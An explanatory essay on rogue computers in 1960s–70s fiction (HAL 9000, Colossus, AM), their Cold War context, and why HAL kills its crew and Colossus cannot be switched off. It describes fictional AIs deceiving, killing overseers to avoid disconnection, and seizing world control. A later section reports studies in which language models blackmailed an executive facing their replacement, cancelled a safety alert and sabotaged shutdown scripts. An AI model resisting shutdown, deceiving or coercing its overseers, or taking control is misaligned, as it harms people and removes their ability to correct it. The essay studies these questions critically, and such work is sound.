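# Rogue computers in 1960s and 1970s fiction and film: HAL, Colossus and AM

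## What are these stories, and what did their makers know about computers?

HAL 9000, Colossus and AM are fictional computers that turn against people. All three first appeared between 1966 and 1968. HAL turns because it receives conflicting orders, Colossus because it pursues the goal its makers gave it despite every human objection, and AM because it hates the species that built it.

D. F. Jones, a British writer who had been a Royal Navy commander in the Second World War, published his first novel, *Colossus*, in 1966. In the novel, a computer runs the nuclear defence of a future North American state, and its builders have sealed it in so that nobody can tamper with it.

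The American writer Harlan Ellison published the short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" in March 1967. AM, the computer in the story, began as a machine for waging a world war that had grown too complicated for people to manage.

Stanley Kubrick directed *2001: A Space Odyssey* and wrote it with the British science fiction author Arthur C. Clarke. The film premiered in Washington on 2 April 1968. HAL runs the spaceship Discovery and keeps its two waking astronauts company.

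*Colossus: The Forbin Project*, Joseph Sargent's film of Jones's novel, followed in April 1970. Its computer does the same job, but for the United States.

Clarke's novel of *2001* came out in July 1968, three months after the film. Kubrick first contacted Clarke in March 1964, and the two wrote a long prose treatment together. The screenplay and the novel then developed side by side, so neither is an adaptation of the other. Abrams (2017), in *What was HAL?*, used Kubrick's archive to trace how Kubrick kept rewriting during and after the shoot. From November 1967, Kubrick cut the narration, a planned opening of interviews with scientists, and much of the explanatory dialogue. Clarke's book kept its explanations, so its readers learned much more about HAL's reasons than the film's first audiences did.

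### Computers and nuclear war

In 1966 it was easy to imagine a computer in charge of missiles. American and Soviet strategy rested on nuclear deterrence, in which neither side attacks because the other could still strike back. The threat of retaliation is convincing only if the side under attack notices in time to respond, and missiles left little time. According to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), American radars of the early 1960s could give about 15 minutes' warning.

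The US Air Force had already relied heavily on computers for an earlier version of this problem, stopping bombers. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the United States responded with a network called SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), and MIT Lincoln Laboratory grew out of that effort. According to the engineering organisation MITRE, SAGE at full size had hundreds of radars, 24 direction centres and 3 combat centres. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* explains that the network's computers combined radar tracks, weather reports and other data and coordinated the weapons. It also notes that each installation had two computers in case one failed.

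The armed services argued about how much a machine of this kind should direct. Wainstein's official history from 1975, *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*, describes how the Army refused in 1955 to let SAGE direct its anti-aircraft guns and missiles. In June 1956 the Secretary of Defense decided that SAGE would direct every air-defence weapon in the country, though its commands would reach the Army's batteries through the Army's own system. SAGE's New York sector began work in June 1958. By then the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and shown that it could build long-range missiles, against which SAGE was useless.

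So the Air Force built a second network to warn of missiles. Its first radar station, at Thule in Greenland, began operating on 30 September 1960. Five days later the radar picked up echoes from the moon, and the system misidentified them as a possible missile attack.

Accounts of what followed differ a good deal. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* reported that "a frantic flap spread over the continent" and that bombers stood ready on the runways. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, gives the popular version, in which the system reported an attack with 99.9 percent certainty, but adds that in some tellings the officers checked the equipment and saw that the warning was false. Wainstein's account is closest to this calmer version. Wainstein writes that the radar had predicted no points of impact, as it would have in a real attack, and that both the air-defence command and the bomber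 command treated the alarm as false. As an official historian, Wainstein had some reason to play down a panic, but this account is the most specific of these and gives a technical reason for the officers' doubt. Engineers later changed the system to filter out the moon.

The alarm did no harm because people decided whether to send the bombers, and they were free to disbelieve the radar. Colossus's makers remove those people from the decision. Kubrick had used a similar idea in *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the comedy he made just before *2001*, in which a Soviet "doomsday machine" responds automatically to any nuclear attack and nobody can call it off.

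### What scientists were saying

The warning closest to these stories appeared in *Science* in May 1960, in a paper by Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) begins by rejecting the comforting belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what people put into it. Wiener's counterexample was a checkers program that chose its moves by scoring factors such as the number and mobility of its pieces. Between games, it reviewed past play and adjusted the weight of each factor to fit the games that ended in wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

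He next argued that a machine may work so fast that people understand what it is doing only after it has finished. This affects control, meaning people's ability to correct, redirect or stop a machine after they have switched it on. A driver using cruise control has this ability because touching the brake turns cruise control off. If mud covers the windscreen, the brake still works, but the driver no longer knows when to press it.

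Wiener also compared the instructions people give machines to the wishes in old tales, which magic grants literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener's industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned he should have stopped production months earlier. He concluded that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". Researchers now use "misalignment" for a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want.

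The danger Wiener had in mind arises only when a machine has the wrong purpose and people can't stop it in time. If they can, a badly chosen purpose only wastes some bottles.

He also applied the argument to nuclear war, six years before Jones's novel. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day help decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine would have to train on war games, because humanity would probably not survive enough real nuclear wars for it to learn from. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points while the country was destroyed. This worry appeared in one of the most widely read scientific journals, though its likeness to *Colossus* does not show that Jones had read the article.

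I. J. Good, a British statistician, had broken German ciphers alongside Alan Turing during the war. Turing said in 1951 that "we should have to expect the machines to take control" at some stage (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012), and Good (1965) developed this idea into an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

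That condition is odd because it makes people's control of the machine depend on the machine's cooperation. Good still opens his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He also found it curious that so few people outside science fiction made his point, and added that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously (a passage reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*). *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) classes this early work as speculation, with neither a formal theory nor observations behind it. That seems fair, because Good had an argument that no machine of the 1960s could have tested.

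Many researchers expected to have such a machine soon. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, forecast in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do". HAL becomes operational somewhat later than that, in 1992 in the film and 1997 in the novel. No such machine existed by 1985, but audiences in 1968 had good reason to find HAL believable, because experts were predicting machines like it.

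### The advisers on *2001*

Good and Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, both advised Kubrick, but the evidence suggests that they had little influence on the story. In an interview for Web of Stories, an archive of filmed recollections, Minsky said that Kubrick would not tell him the plot, so he knew little about HAL except that the film would include an intelligent machine. Minsky did sketch the mechanical hands of the ship's small pods, probably on the back of an envelope, and he remembered the job as about three days' work. He also gave at least one opinion on computing. In *Advising Stanley Kubrick on "2001"*, he recalled saying of machines that talk, "I doubt that they'll understand what they're saying very well." Kubrick did not follow him on this point, since HAL plainly does understand.

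The computer scientist David Stork, who interviewed Minsky for a documentary about HAL, rates Minsky's influence much higher, behind only Kubrick's and Clarke's in shaping the film's vision of computing. He may be right about how the machines look and what they can do, but Minsky is unlikely to have helped write a plot he had not heard.

Good's part is harder to establish. Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009) says he went to Hollywood briefly in 1967 to advise on scientific issues, but a blog from the university's library puts the work before his move to the United States that year. The earlier date looks more likely, since Kubrick shot the film in England, where Good then lived, and finished with the actors in July 1966. The Guardian's *Irving John "Jack" Good* reports only that Kubrick called on him during the making of the film. Szczerbakiewicz (2026), in *Daisy, Daisy, I'm Crazy*, describes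 Good as a consultant on HAL's character but does not name any idea that came from him. Clarke certainly used Good's name in the story, together with Minsky's, to explain how HAL can think, as the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* notes.

IBM gave more practical help. According to Abrams, it supplied equipment and drew up a design for the ship's computer, which Kubrick rejected as too complex. Kubrick later asked his assistant whether IBM knew that a main theme of the film was "a psychotic computer". The assistant had already told the company more than once. IBM didn't object as long as nobody connected its name with the equipment that failed, but it later wanted its logos removed from Discovery's instrument panels and advised its employees not to see the film. The order of events suggests that the scriptwriters came up with the breakdown and the experts heard about it afterwards,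 if at all.

### Asimov's Laws and the robot that refused

Science fiction readers of the 1960s already knew a reason why machines would not behave like this. The American writer Isaac Asimov had set out Three Laws of Robotics in his story "Runaround" (1942), where makers build the laws into every robot's brain. The First Law forbids a robot to hurt a person or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey people unless an order would break the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless doing so would break either of the others.

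The ranking is meant to resolve goal conflicts, in which a machine cannot fully satisfy all its instructions. A heating system has a goal conflict in a cold week if its owner has told it to keep the house at 21 degrees and to spend no more than £3 a day. Asimov knew that a ranking does not resolve every conflict, and he based many of his plots on the cases it leaves unsettled. In "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury casually order a robot to fetch selenium from a dangerous spot. Because the robot was expensive, its makers have strengthened the Third Law, which requires it to protect itself. At a certain distance from the selenium, the weak order and the strengthened law balance, and the robot runs in circles until one of the men risks his life and the First Law overrides both.

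Wiener doubted that built-in obedience could last in a clever machine. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," he wrote. He was thinking of educated Greek slaves whose Roman masters were less educated than they were.

Asimov's Third Law makes self-protection a separate rule. Decades later, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, whose argument Burden et al. summarise, held that a machine with almost any goal would tend to protect itself without such a rule, because it cannot achieve the goal if it no longer exists. Staying switched on would then be an instrumental goal, something a machine seeks only because it helps with another goal, much as people usually renew a passport because they want to travel. Asimov's robots have a First and Second Law that rank above self-protection, but a machine of this kind would have no such laws unless somebody managed to add them.

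Kubrick and Clarke began with Asimov's convention. In an early draft of *2001*, the machine is a roughly human-shaped robot named Socrates that oversees research into long hibernation for space travel. During a demonstration for a visiting senator, its designer orders it to cut off the oxygen to two sleeping men. Socrates refuses and cites the First Law. In a later draft, the machine is a ship's computer named Athena, and it cites a narrower rule, "Directive 15", which forbids leaving the ship unattended. Athena will not let the astronaut Bowman go out after the drifting antenna, and he has to alter its program while the antenna floats further away. The finished film never mentions the Laws, and HAL turns off the life support of three sleeping crew members, nearly the same act that Socrates refused to carry out.

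## Why does HAL kill the crew?

HAL kills four of the five men aboard Discovery, and nobody in the film explains why. Clarke gave a reason in the novel, Kubrick gave a different one in an interview, and the sequel, *2010*, revised Clarke's explanation.

### What happens on the ship

In the film, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole are awake on the way to Jupiter while three colleagues hibernate. HAL asks Bowman whether he is having second thoughts, and says it suspects there are "some extremely odd things" about the mission. Bowman guesses that HAL is working on a psychology report about the crew. HAL agrees, and almost at once says that the AE-35, a unit that keeps the radio antenna pointed at Earth, will fail within 72 hours.

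Bowman fetches the unit, and the two men can find nothing wrong with it. HAL suggests putting it back and letting it fail. When Mission Control then reports that its own HAL 9000 on Earth thinks the ship's computer has made a mistake, HAL blames human error.

The astronauts shut themselves in one of the ship's pods, where HAL cannot hear them. They agree to put the unit back and, if it keeps working, to disconnect HAL. This would switch off HAL's higher functions but leave the ship's basic systems running. HAL reads their lips through the pod's window.

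When Poole goes out to replace the unit, HAL attacks him with Poole's own pod and sends him tumbling into space. Bowman takes another pod to retrieve him and leaves his helmet behind. HAL turns off the sleepers' life support and refuses to let Bowman back in. It tells him that it knows about the plan to disconnect it and that "this mission is too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it".

Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock, climbs into the room that houses HAL's memory and pulls out the modules one at a time while HAL pleads with him. Then a recording plays in which Heywood Floyd, the official in charge of the secret, explains that an object buried on the moon has sent a signal towards Jupiter. In a line that Szczerbakiewicz quotes, Floyd says that on board this was known "only by your HAL 9000 computer".

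People can stop HAL, but only late. Its builders made it possible for a person to enter a room and remove its modules, but they also gave it control of the doors, pods and life support, and cameras that let it discover the crew's plan to disconnect it.

Clarke's novel *2001: A Space Odyssey* has no lip-reading, and the ship is bound for Saturn. Earth openly orders the crew to disconnect HAL. The chief programmer, Dr Simonson, says that two HAL 9000s on the ground agree on the diagnosis, "a programming conflict", and starts to read out the steps. The antenna loses contact with Earth mid-sentence. Bowman tries to aim it by hand and suspects that a false control signal is pushing it away.

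After Poole's death, Bowman asks for manual control of the hibernation units to wake all three sleepers. HAL argues, and Bowman takes this as "the first hint of mutiny". According to the study guide SparkNotes, Bowman gets control by threatening to disconnect HAL, and HAL opens the airlock doors as the men begin to wake. The escaping air kills them and nearly kills Bowman.

### The rival explanations

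Clarke explains the killings in chapter 27 of the novel. According to LitCharts' *Chapter 27*, HAL has had to hide the mission's purpose from Bowman and Poole since the voyage began, and this conflict between truth and "the concealment of truth" leads it into errors. These errors include the false fault reports. HAL might have coped with the conflict, but it then faces disconnection, which it regards as death, and it kills to defend itself.

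Before they finished shooting, Kubrick and Clarke had already attributed HAL's breakdown to conflicting instructions. A fan transcribed one of their drafts and put it online as Kubrick and Clarke's *2001* (1989). In pages dated 13 December 1965, after Bowman has disconnected HAL, Simonson appears on the screen to explain what went wrong. He plays a tape from two months earlier, in which Poole asks whether the mission is only a continuation of the space programme and HAL answers that it is. Simonson says that HAL was lying on orders from Earth, but had "the usual reinforced truth programming" in everything else. HAL could not reconcile the two sets of instructions and developed something like neurotic symptoms.

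Simonson also explains why the trouble appeared in the antenna. HAL may have blamed the people on Earth for its contradictory programming, so its symptoms centred on the link with them. The prospect of disconnection was the final pressure on HAL, which had never been unconscious and must have taken it for death. Simonson says, "We have ordered him to disobey his conscience," but he calls the whole theory very speculative.

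Another copy of this draft, Scrite's *2001 a space odyssey script* (2024), includes an earlier message in which Mission Control plays down the problem, even though HAL controls the air supply. Mission Control says that other recent HAL 9000s have made "obsessional" errors of this type, almost always about a single detail, and that nobody is certain of the cause.

Kubrick kept trying other versions. A reporter who visited his archive for The Register's *2001* (2018) found an early script in which a second HAL tells Bowman to go ahead because the first has become "dangerously unreliable". In screenplay papers from February 1966 that Abrams quotes, Kubrick described HAL as a conscious being "capable of pain and pleasure". None of this reached the screen. Szczerbakiewicz attributes the cuts to Kubrick's fear of losing IBM's support, but IBM had not objected to the plot, and Kubrick was cutting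 explanations throughout the film.

Kubrick gave his own account after the film's release, in an interview with Joseph Gelmis for *The Film Director as Superstar*, conducted in person in 1968 and by letter through 1969. He said HAL had an acute emotional crisis because it "could not accept evidence of his own fallibility". He did not mention the secret HAL was keeping from the crew. His account fits how HAL behaves after tests find no fault in the unit it said would fail, but it doesn't explain why HAL made that error. In Clarke's account, the conflict over keeping the secret causes the error, so the two accounts are compatible.

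Szczerbakiewicz instead reads the fault report as deliberate. HAL has just hinted at its doubts to Bowman and invents a fault to change the subject. The timing in the film fits this reading well, but the reading conflicts with Kubrick's explanation that HAL could not come to terms with its own fallibility, since a bluff would not be a mistake.

Clarke returned to the question in his 1982 novel *2010: Odyssey Two*, where HAL's creator, Dr Chandra, restarts the computer and investigates. He finds that HAL's purpose was to process information "without distortion or concealment", and that the order to hide the discovery on the moon trapped it in a "Hofstadter-Moebius loop". Clarke made up this term, which names the earlier conflict but doesn't add a mechanism. It combines the names of Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote about self-referential systems, and August Möbius, the mathematician of the one-sided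 strip.

The 1984 film *2010: The Year We Make Contact* focuses more on who is to blame. In it, Chandra says that HAL was told to lie "by people who find it easy to lie". Floyd protests that he knew nothing about it, and the blame passes to the White House, whereas in the novel he shares the blame.

### Did HAL kill so that it could stop lying?

In the novel *2001*, the threat of disconnection turns HAL to violence. Many summaries of the story say that HAL kills the crew so that it will have nobody left to deceive, but the books only partly support this. One phrase does support that explanation. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2020), in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, quotes the lines in which HAL decides to protect itself, where Clarke writes that HAL "would remove the source of his frustrations".

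If HAL only wants to be honest again, as this theory holds, it has very little reason to kill the three sleepers. In the novel, according to SparkNotes, they already know the secret, so HAL has nothing to hide from them. In the 1965 draft, their commander was going to tell Bowman and Poole everything once he woke up. HAL could therefore have ended the lie by waking the sleepers. Killing them makes sense if HAL expects them to help Bowman disconnect it.

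The *2010* novel is closer to the popular version. Chandra guesses that HAL saw killing its colleagues as the only way out of its situation.

In the first film, HAL tells Bowman that it acted because the astronauts planned to disconnect it and because the mission was important. HAL may therefore have wanted to stay on only as a means of completing the mission. But HAL also says it is afraid while Bowman is removing its memory, when it can no longer control the mission, so the film also allows that HAL wanted to survive regardless of the mission.

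### Working through the two orders

Suppose HAL has only two orders and no instruction about which matters more. One is to report accurately to the crew, without distorting or withholding any information it has. The other is to conceal the mission's purpose from Bowman and Poole. Poole then asks, as he does in the 1965 draft, whether this is just a voyage of exploration.

| HAL's option | Does it report accurately? | Does it conceal the purpose? |
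|---|---|---|
| Tell Poole the truth | Yes | No |
| Decline to answer | In part: it says nothing false but withholds something | Mostly, though a refusal hints at a secret |
| Lie | No | Yes |
| Tell Earth about the conflict and ask Poole to wait | Not yet | Mostly, while the answer is pending |
| Kill everyone who could ask | Yes, but only because nobody is left to inform | Yes |

Only the last option, killing the crew, fully satisfies both orders. HAL doesn't have to hate anyone to choose it. The orders include nothing about keeping people alive, because whoever wrote them took that for granted.

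Ranking HAL's orders for accuracy and concealment would not by itself prevent the killings, because killing the crew satisfies both orders. If accuracy comes first, HAL can tell the truth or kill the crew, and concealment then rules out telling the truth. If concealment comes first, HAL can lie or kill the crew, and accuracy then rules out lying.

HAL needs a rule that outranks both accuracy and concealment, such as a ban on harming the crew, which is roughly Asimov's First Law. Once killing is ruled out, HAL's behavior depends on which of the other two ranks higher. HAL tells Poole the truth if accuracy comes first, and the planners lose their secret. If concealment comes first, HAL declines to answer, which hides most of the secret without a false statement, or lies if even a hint would reveal too much.

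HAL cannot obey both orders by declining to answer, because the first order, in Chandra's phrase, requires reporting "without distortion or concealment". If "report accurately" meant only "say nothing false", HAL could keep the secret by staying silent, much as a doctor can refuse to discuss another patient.

A duty to report conflicts would instead give the problem to people who can change the orders. There was time to report, since in the 1965 draft a message takes about half an hour to reach Earth and the trouble had been building for two months. Mission Control might have released the secret early or told HAL that it could decline to answer. It might also have repeated its order to lie, but it would at least have known that the computer running the ship was in difficulty. The duty also has to apply before things go wrong, because by Simonson's account HAL turned against the link with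 Earth itself.

### Is HAL guilty of murder?

Dennett's essay first appeared in *HAL's Legacy*, a collection edited by David Stork on HAL's influence on the design of intelligent machines. He starts from the legal idea of *mens rea*, a guilty mind, which requires purposes or beliefs of the wrong kind, or negligence, but no feelings of guilt. Dennett thinks Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a game in 1996, already had limited purposes and beliefs, because crediting it with them is the best way to predict its moves. To be morally responsible, a machine must also have beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. HAL seems to qualify, since it notices, for instance, that it has never met anything quite like the faulty unit before.

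Dennett then looks for excuses a court might accept. One is that HAL may have been insane. If it had states that worked like emotions, they could have broken down under the strain of the mission or after a hardware fault, and HAL would be less responsible, as an insane person would be.

HAL's training may also have amounted to brainwashing. Dennett's test is whether an agent can still respond to reasons and new evidence, and he thinks the only sign that HAL could not is its mistake. The story contains better evidence of this. HAL dismisses a bench test and the verdict of an identical computer, and in the novel it tells Bowman that it is incapable of error.

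Dennett takes duress most seriously as an excuse for HAL, as when someone kills in self-defence. Bowman puts HAL's memory modules out of its reach without destroying them, so Dennett would call the disconnection an assault that leaves HAL in a coma it might wake from. HAL may not have known that it could wake up again, in which case its trainers would share the blame for not telling it. If it also believed that the mission would fail without it, it faced the same dilemma as a person who values a cause above everything else.

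Self-defence might excuse HAL's attack on Poole, who had agreed to disconnect it. It is a much weaker excuse for killing the sleepers in the film, who have threatened nobody and cannot move. Dennett points out that letting someone die out of fear for one's own life is not murder, but HAL actively kills the sleepers by switching off the machines that keep them alive.

Dennett also objects to Clarke's premise that HAL is both heuristic and foolproof. The H in HAL stands for "heuristically", and a heuristic is a rule of thumb that saves time by ignoring most of the possibilities. A chess program cannot follow every line of play to the end, so it drops the ones that look bad, and sometimes drops the winning one. A heuristic machine can therefore make mistakes, however rarely. Dennett quotes Alan Turing's remark from the 1940s that a machine expected to be infallible "cannot also be intelligent".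 Dennett accepts that HAL could be extremely reliable, and that calling it foolproof "by any practical definition of the words" leaves a little room for error.

HAL does not accept that it could be wrong, and Kubrick's explanation is strongest on this point. A computer that is certain it cannot be wrong will attribute every disagreement to human error. It will then see any attempt to correct it as a mistake that threatens the mission, and it will have no reason to tolerate the attempt.

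### Language models in HAL's position

*Agentic Misalignment*, a June 2025 study led by Aengus Lynch at the AI company Anthropic, put real AI systems in a similar position. It tested 16 language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Each model managed a fictional company's email and had a harmless business goal. In the main scenario, some emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model at five o'clock that afternoon, and others showed that he was having an affair.

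Many of the models blackmailed him. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. The researchers also varied the two pressures that Clarke combines in chapter 27. In some versions the company's new direction conflicted with the model's goal, in some the model faced replacement, and in some both applied. Either pressure alone made some models misbehave. In a version about leaking company documents, the models behaved well in all or nearly all runs when neither pressure was present. Clarke's HAL might have lived with its conflict if nobody had threatened it, whereas some of these models misbehaved when they faced only a conflict over goals.

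In one test that closely resembled the film, the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs. The researchers also tried adding plain instructions, including one that HAL's orders lacked, not to jeopardise human safety. These instructions made harmful behaviour less common but did not come close to ending it.

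The researchers acknowledged that the scenarios were contrived. They had closed off most of the milder options and made the affair hard for the model to miss, and they knew of no such behaviour in real use. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of runs when it stated that the scenario was real, but in under 7 percent when it stated that it was a test. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, criticises research on AI scheming more generally, comparing it with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, in which researchers relied on striking anecdotes and read human motives into the apes' behaviour. The results therefore show what these models could do under pressure in a scenario designed to elicit bad behaviour, but they are a poor guide to how often a model would behave that way at work.

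In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave AI models simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, each model learned that the computer would shut down before it could finish. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models faced conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to let the machine shut down, rather than a threat to their survival. When they repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro and stated that the shutdown took priority over the task, the sabotage stopped. Ranking the orders was enough because the models had no way to satisfy both, whereas HAL can satisfy both of its orders by killing the crew.

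A later Palisade paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), reported that some models still interfered with shutdown despite explicit instructions not to, in up to 97 percent of runs in one setup. The rate depended heavily on the wording. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put the rules they most want a model to follow.

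## Why can nobody switch off Colossus?

Colossus's makers designed it so that nobody could switch it off. In Jones's novel, the computer sits inside the Rocky Mountains, and the President of the United States of North America gives it permanent command of the country's nuclear missiles. The 1970 film adds a radioactive moat and gives the computer a nuclear reactor so that nobody can cut off its power.

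The makers feared that if one official could stop Colossus, a Soviet agent could bribe or threaten that official just before an attack. Their fear is reasonable, since Jack Fisher, a senior mathematician in the office that programs Colossus in the novel, is a Soviet spy. The President is also glad to be rid of the responsibility, and his government expects an unemotional machine to make the world safer.

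The protection that keeps intruders out of Colossus also keeps out Charles Forbin, its chief designer, so he can't get in to switch it off.

Pynadath (2007), in the humorous column *Evil AI @ The Movies*, attributes the difference between HAL and Colossus to who funded them. HAL came from a space exploration programme, which let an astronaut disconnect it, while Colossus came from a military programme whose planners feared other people more than the technology. That fear explains why the builders wanted a sealed machine, but it doesn't show that they needed one.

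The government in the story could have required several people in different places to agree before Colossus stopped, so that no single spy could stop it. It could also have arranged for control of the missiles to return to human officers whenever the computer stopped, so that an enemy who stopped it would still face the defences that existed before Colossus. Both arrangements carry some risk, since an enemy might recruit enough spies or attack during the handover. The government avoids those risks by accepting that it can do nothing if Colossus itself goes wrong.

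In his Sci-fi Interfaces review, *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*, the designer Chris Noessel finds nearly all of the film believable except the decision to build a computer that nobody can switch off. He grants that it is hard to decide who should be able to switch it off, and when, but he thinks engineers would have to settle the question.

### How people lose control

In both versions, Colossus soon reports that the Soviet Union has a similar computer. The Soviets then reveal Guardian, which commands their missiles. Colossus asks for a direct link to Guardian. In the novel, Forbin agrees because the request seems to fit the computer's job of defending the country. In the film, the President agrees because he hopes to find out what Guardian can do.

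In the film, the computers start with multiplication tables and reach calculus in less than an hour. Within a few hours, Forbin's team finds a new result about gravitation in the printout. The computers then settle on a language that no person can read. This is worse than the delay Wiener had warned about, because Forbin's team never catches up.

Both governments fear that the computers are trading military secrets, so they cut the link. Colossus and Guardian demand that it be restored, and when the leaders refuse, each computer fires a missile at the other's country. In the novel, the computers destroy both missiles once the leaders give in, but the explosions still kill thousands. In the film, Colossus intercepts the missile heading for Texas, but the Soviets fail to reconnect Guardian in time, and the American missile destroys a Siberian oil field and a nearby town. The governments tell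 the public that a test went wrong and that a meteorite hit Siberia.

From then on, Colossus watches Forbin through cameras and microphones. Forbin and his colleague Cleo Markham pretend to be lovers because he hopes the computer will leave them unobserved in bed, where she can pass on messages from the rest of the team. In the film, Colossus grants them this privacy and the romance becomes real.

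Colossus finally announces that it controls the world, and orders people to build an even larger computer. The new computer is to be on the Isle of Wight in the novel and on Crete, which 500,000 people must leave, in the film. In both, Colossus tells Forbin that people will come to love it. The film ends with his answer, "Never!", while the novel ends less certainly, with "Never?".

### Four attempts to regain control

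| Attempt | What people assumed | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the link (both versions) | The computers would have to accept it | They fired missiles until the leaders restored it |
| Forbin's talks with Guardian's creator (both; a secret meeting in Europe in the film) | The two scientists could work together without the computers stopping them | The computers had the Soviet scientist killed; in the film, they threatened Moscow to get this done |
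| Overloading Colossus with a disguised test program (film) | It would run the program as routine maintenance | The overload failed, and Colossus had the programmers shot |
| Secretly disarming the warheads (both) | It could not tell a disabled warhead from a live one | It found the sabotage and set off warheads where they stood |

The fourth plan has the best chance, because Forbin recognizes that Colossus's power over people comes from its missiles. Its makers sealed the computer, but crews still have to service the missiles. In the film, the governments expect to need three years to replace the triggers with fakes. Colossus then orders the governments to aim the missiles at countries outside its control, because it cannot do so itself, and the crews use this work to disarm the missiles faster.

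Even so, the crews have to disarm nearly every missile before Colossus notices, because a few live ones could destroy several cities. In the film, Colossus lets people believe the plan is working and then detonates two missiles in their silos, one in each country, killing thousands. In the novel, it detonates a warhead that the crews have tampered with and fires a Soviet missile at Los Angeles as punishment.

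At this stage, an off switch would have been enough only if it worked before Colossus could launch. The best time to keep control was before the President gave Colossus control of the missiles, when Forbin had doubts and the President dismissed them.

### What "prevent war" leaves out

Unlike HAL, whose goals conflict, Colossus has a single purpose and believes it has achieved it. RetroZap's *Colossus* quotes the computer's broadcast in the film: "The object in constructing me was to prevent war. This object is attained."

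Most of what Colossus does follows from its purpose of preventing war. It cannot do that if people switch it off or take away its missiles, so protecting itself and the missiles becomes an instrumental goal. It also needs Guardian, because by itself it can restrain only one of the two sides. People might start a war or cut the link again, so it has a reason to watch them and punish sabotage. A larger computer would help with all of this.

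Noessel lists several of these steps, including acquiring better hardware, gaining more control over people and seizing weapons. He points out that Forbin's team did nothing to prevent them.

Critics disagree about whether the goal of keeping the peace explains everything Colossus does. A review in Strange Horizons treats absolute power as part of that goal, since Colossus must control humanity to keep the peace. SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* describes a machine that "develops ambitions of its own". The takeover doesn't require such ambitions, but the film's Colossus also promises to deal with famine, overpopulation and disease. Ending famine might prevent some wars, but Colossus's result about gravitation is harder to explain this way.

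The order did not limit how many people Colossus could kill or how much it could control people's lives. Colossus's makers wanted peace so that people could live safely and run their own countries, but they seem to have thought this purpose too obvious to include. Colossus can kill the people of Los Angeles without breaking its order if it counts the attack as a punishment rather than a war.

A ban on harming people would have saved HAL's crew, but Colossus's makers could not use one. They built Colossus to deter an enemy by threatening millions of deaths, and a machine that could never kill could not do that. They could have given it a narrower order, such as to deter attacks on the country, leave all other decisions to the government, and return the missiles on request. But returning the missiles requires a way for people to take back control, which the designers deliberately left out.

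### Is Colossus right to rule?

In the film, Colossus argues that people are better off ruled by it than by one another, and that the freedom they are losing is an illusion. It offers them "the peace of plenty and content or the peace of unburied death", a line quoted in TCM's *The Forbin Project*. According to Pynadath, Colossus expects people to defend its rule out of self-interest.

Noessel takes this argument fairly seriously. We already accept some harm for a larger benefit, as with an injection, and we sometimes overrule people who cannot judge their own interests, as when an adult roughly grabs a toddler who is heading for a motorway. Noessel thinks Colossus may see humanity in a similar way. He estimates that war has killed between 150 million and 1 billion people in history, so a machine that only counts lives might accept a million deaths to prevent another billion.

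This argument depends on Colossus being right about the future. Noessel notices that the film gives little evidence of this, since the audience mostly hears about the computer's intelligence from Forbin. He also points out that people got through the Cold War without a world dictator, helped by diplomacy, public pressure and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who correctly judged a missile warning in 1983 to be false. People may simply have been lucky, so their survival doesn't prove that the danger was small. But Colossus would have killed thousands of people to prevent a nuclear war that, in our history, did not happen.

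Noessel mainly objects that people had no panic button. He also thinks Colossus should have explained its predictions and plans, as an adult would comfort the toddler and explain the danger. Instead it makes demands and kills people when they fail to meet them, even the Siberians whose government was trying to comply. The toddler comparison also has a weakness because parents lose the right to overrule their children when the children grow up, while Colossus does not plan to give up its power.

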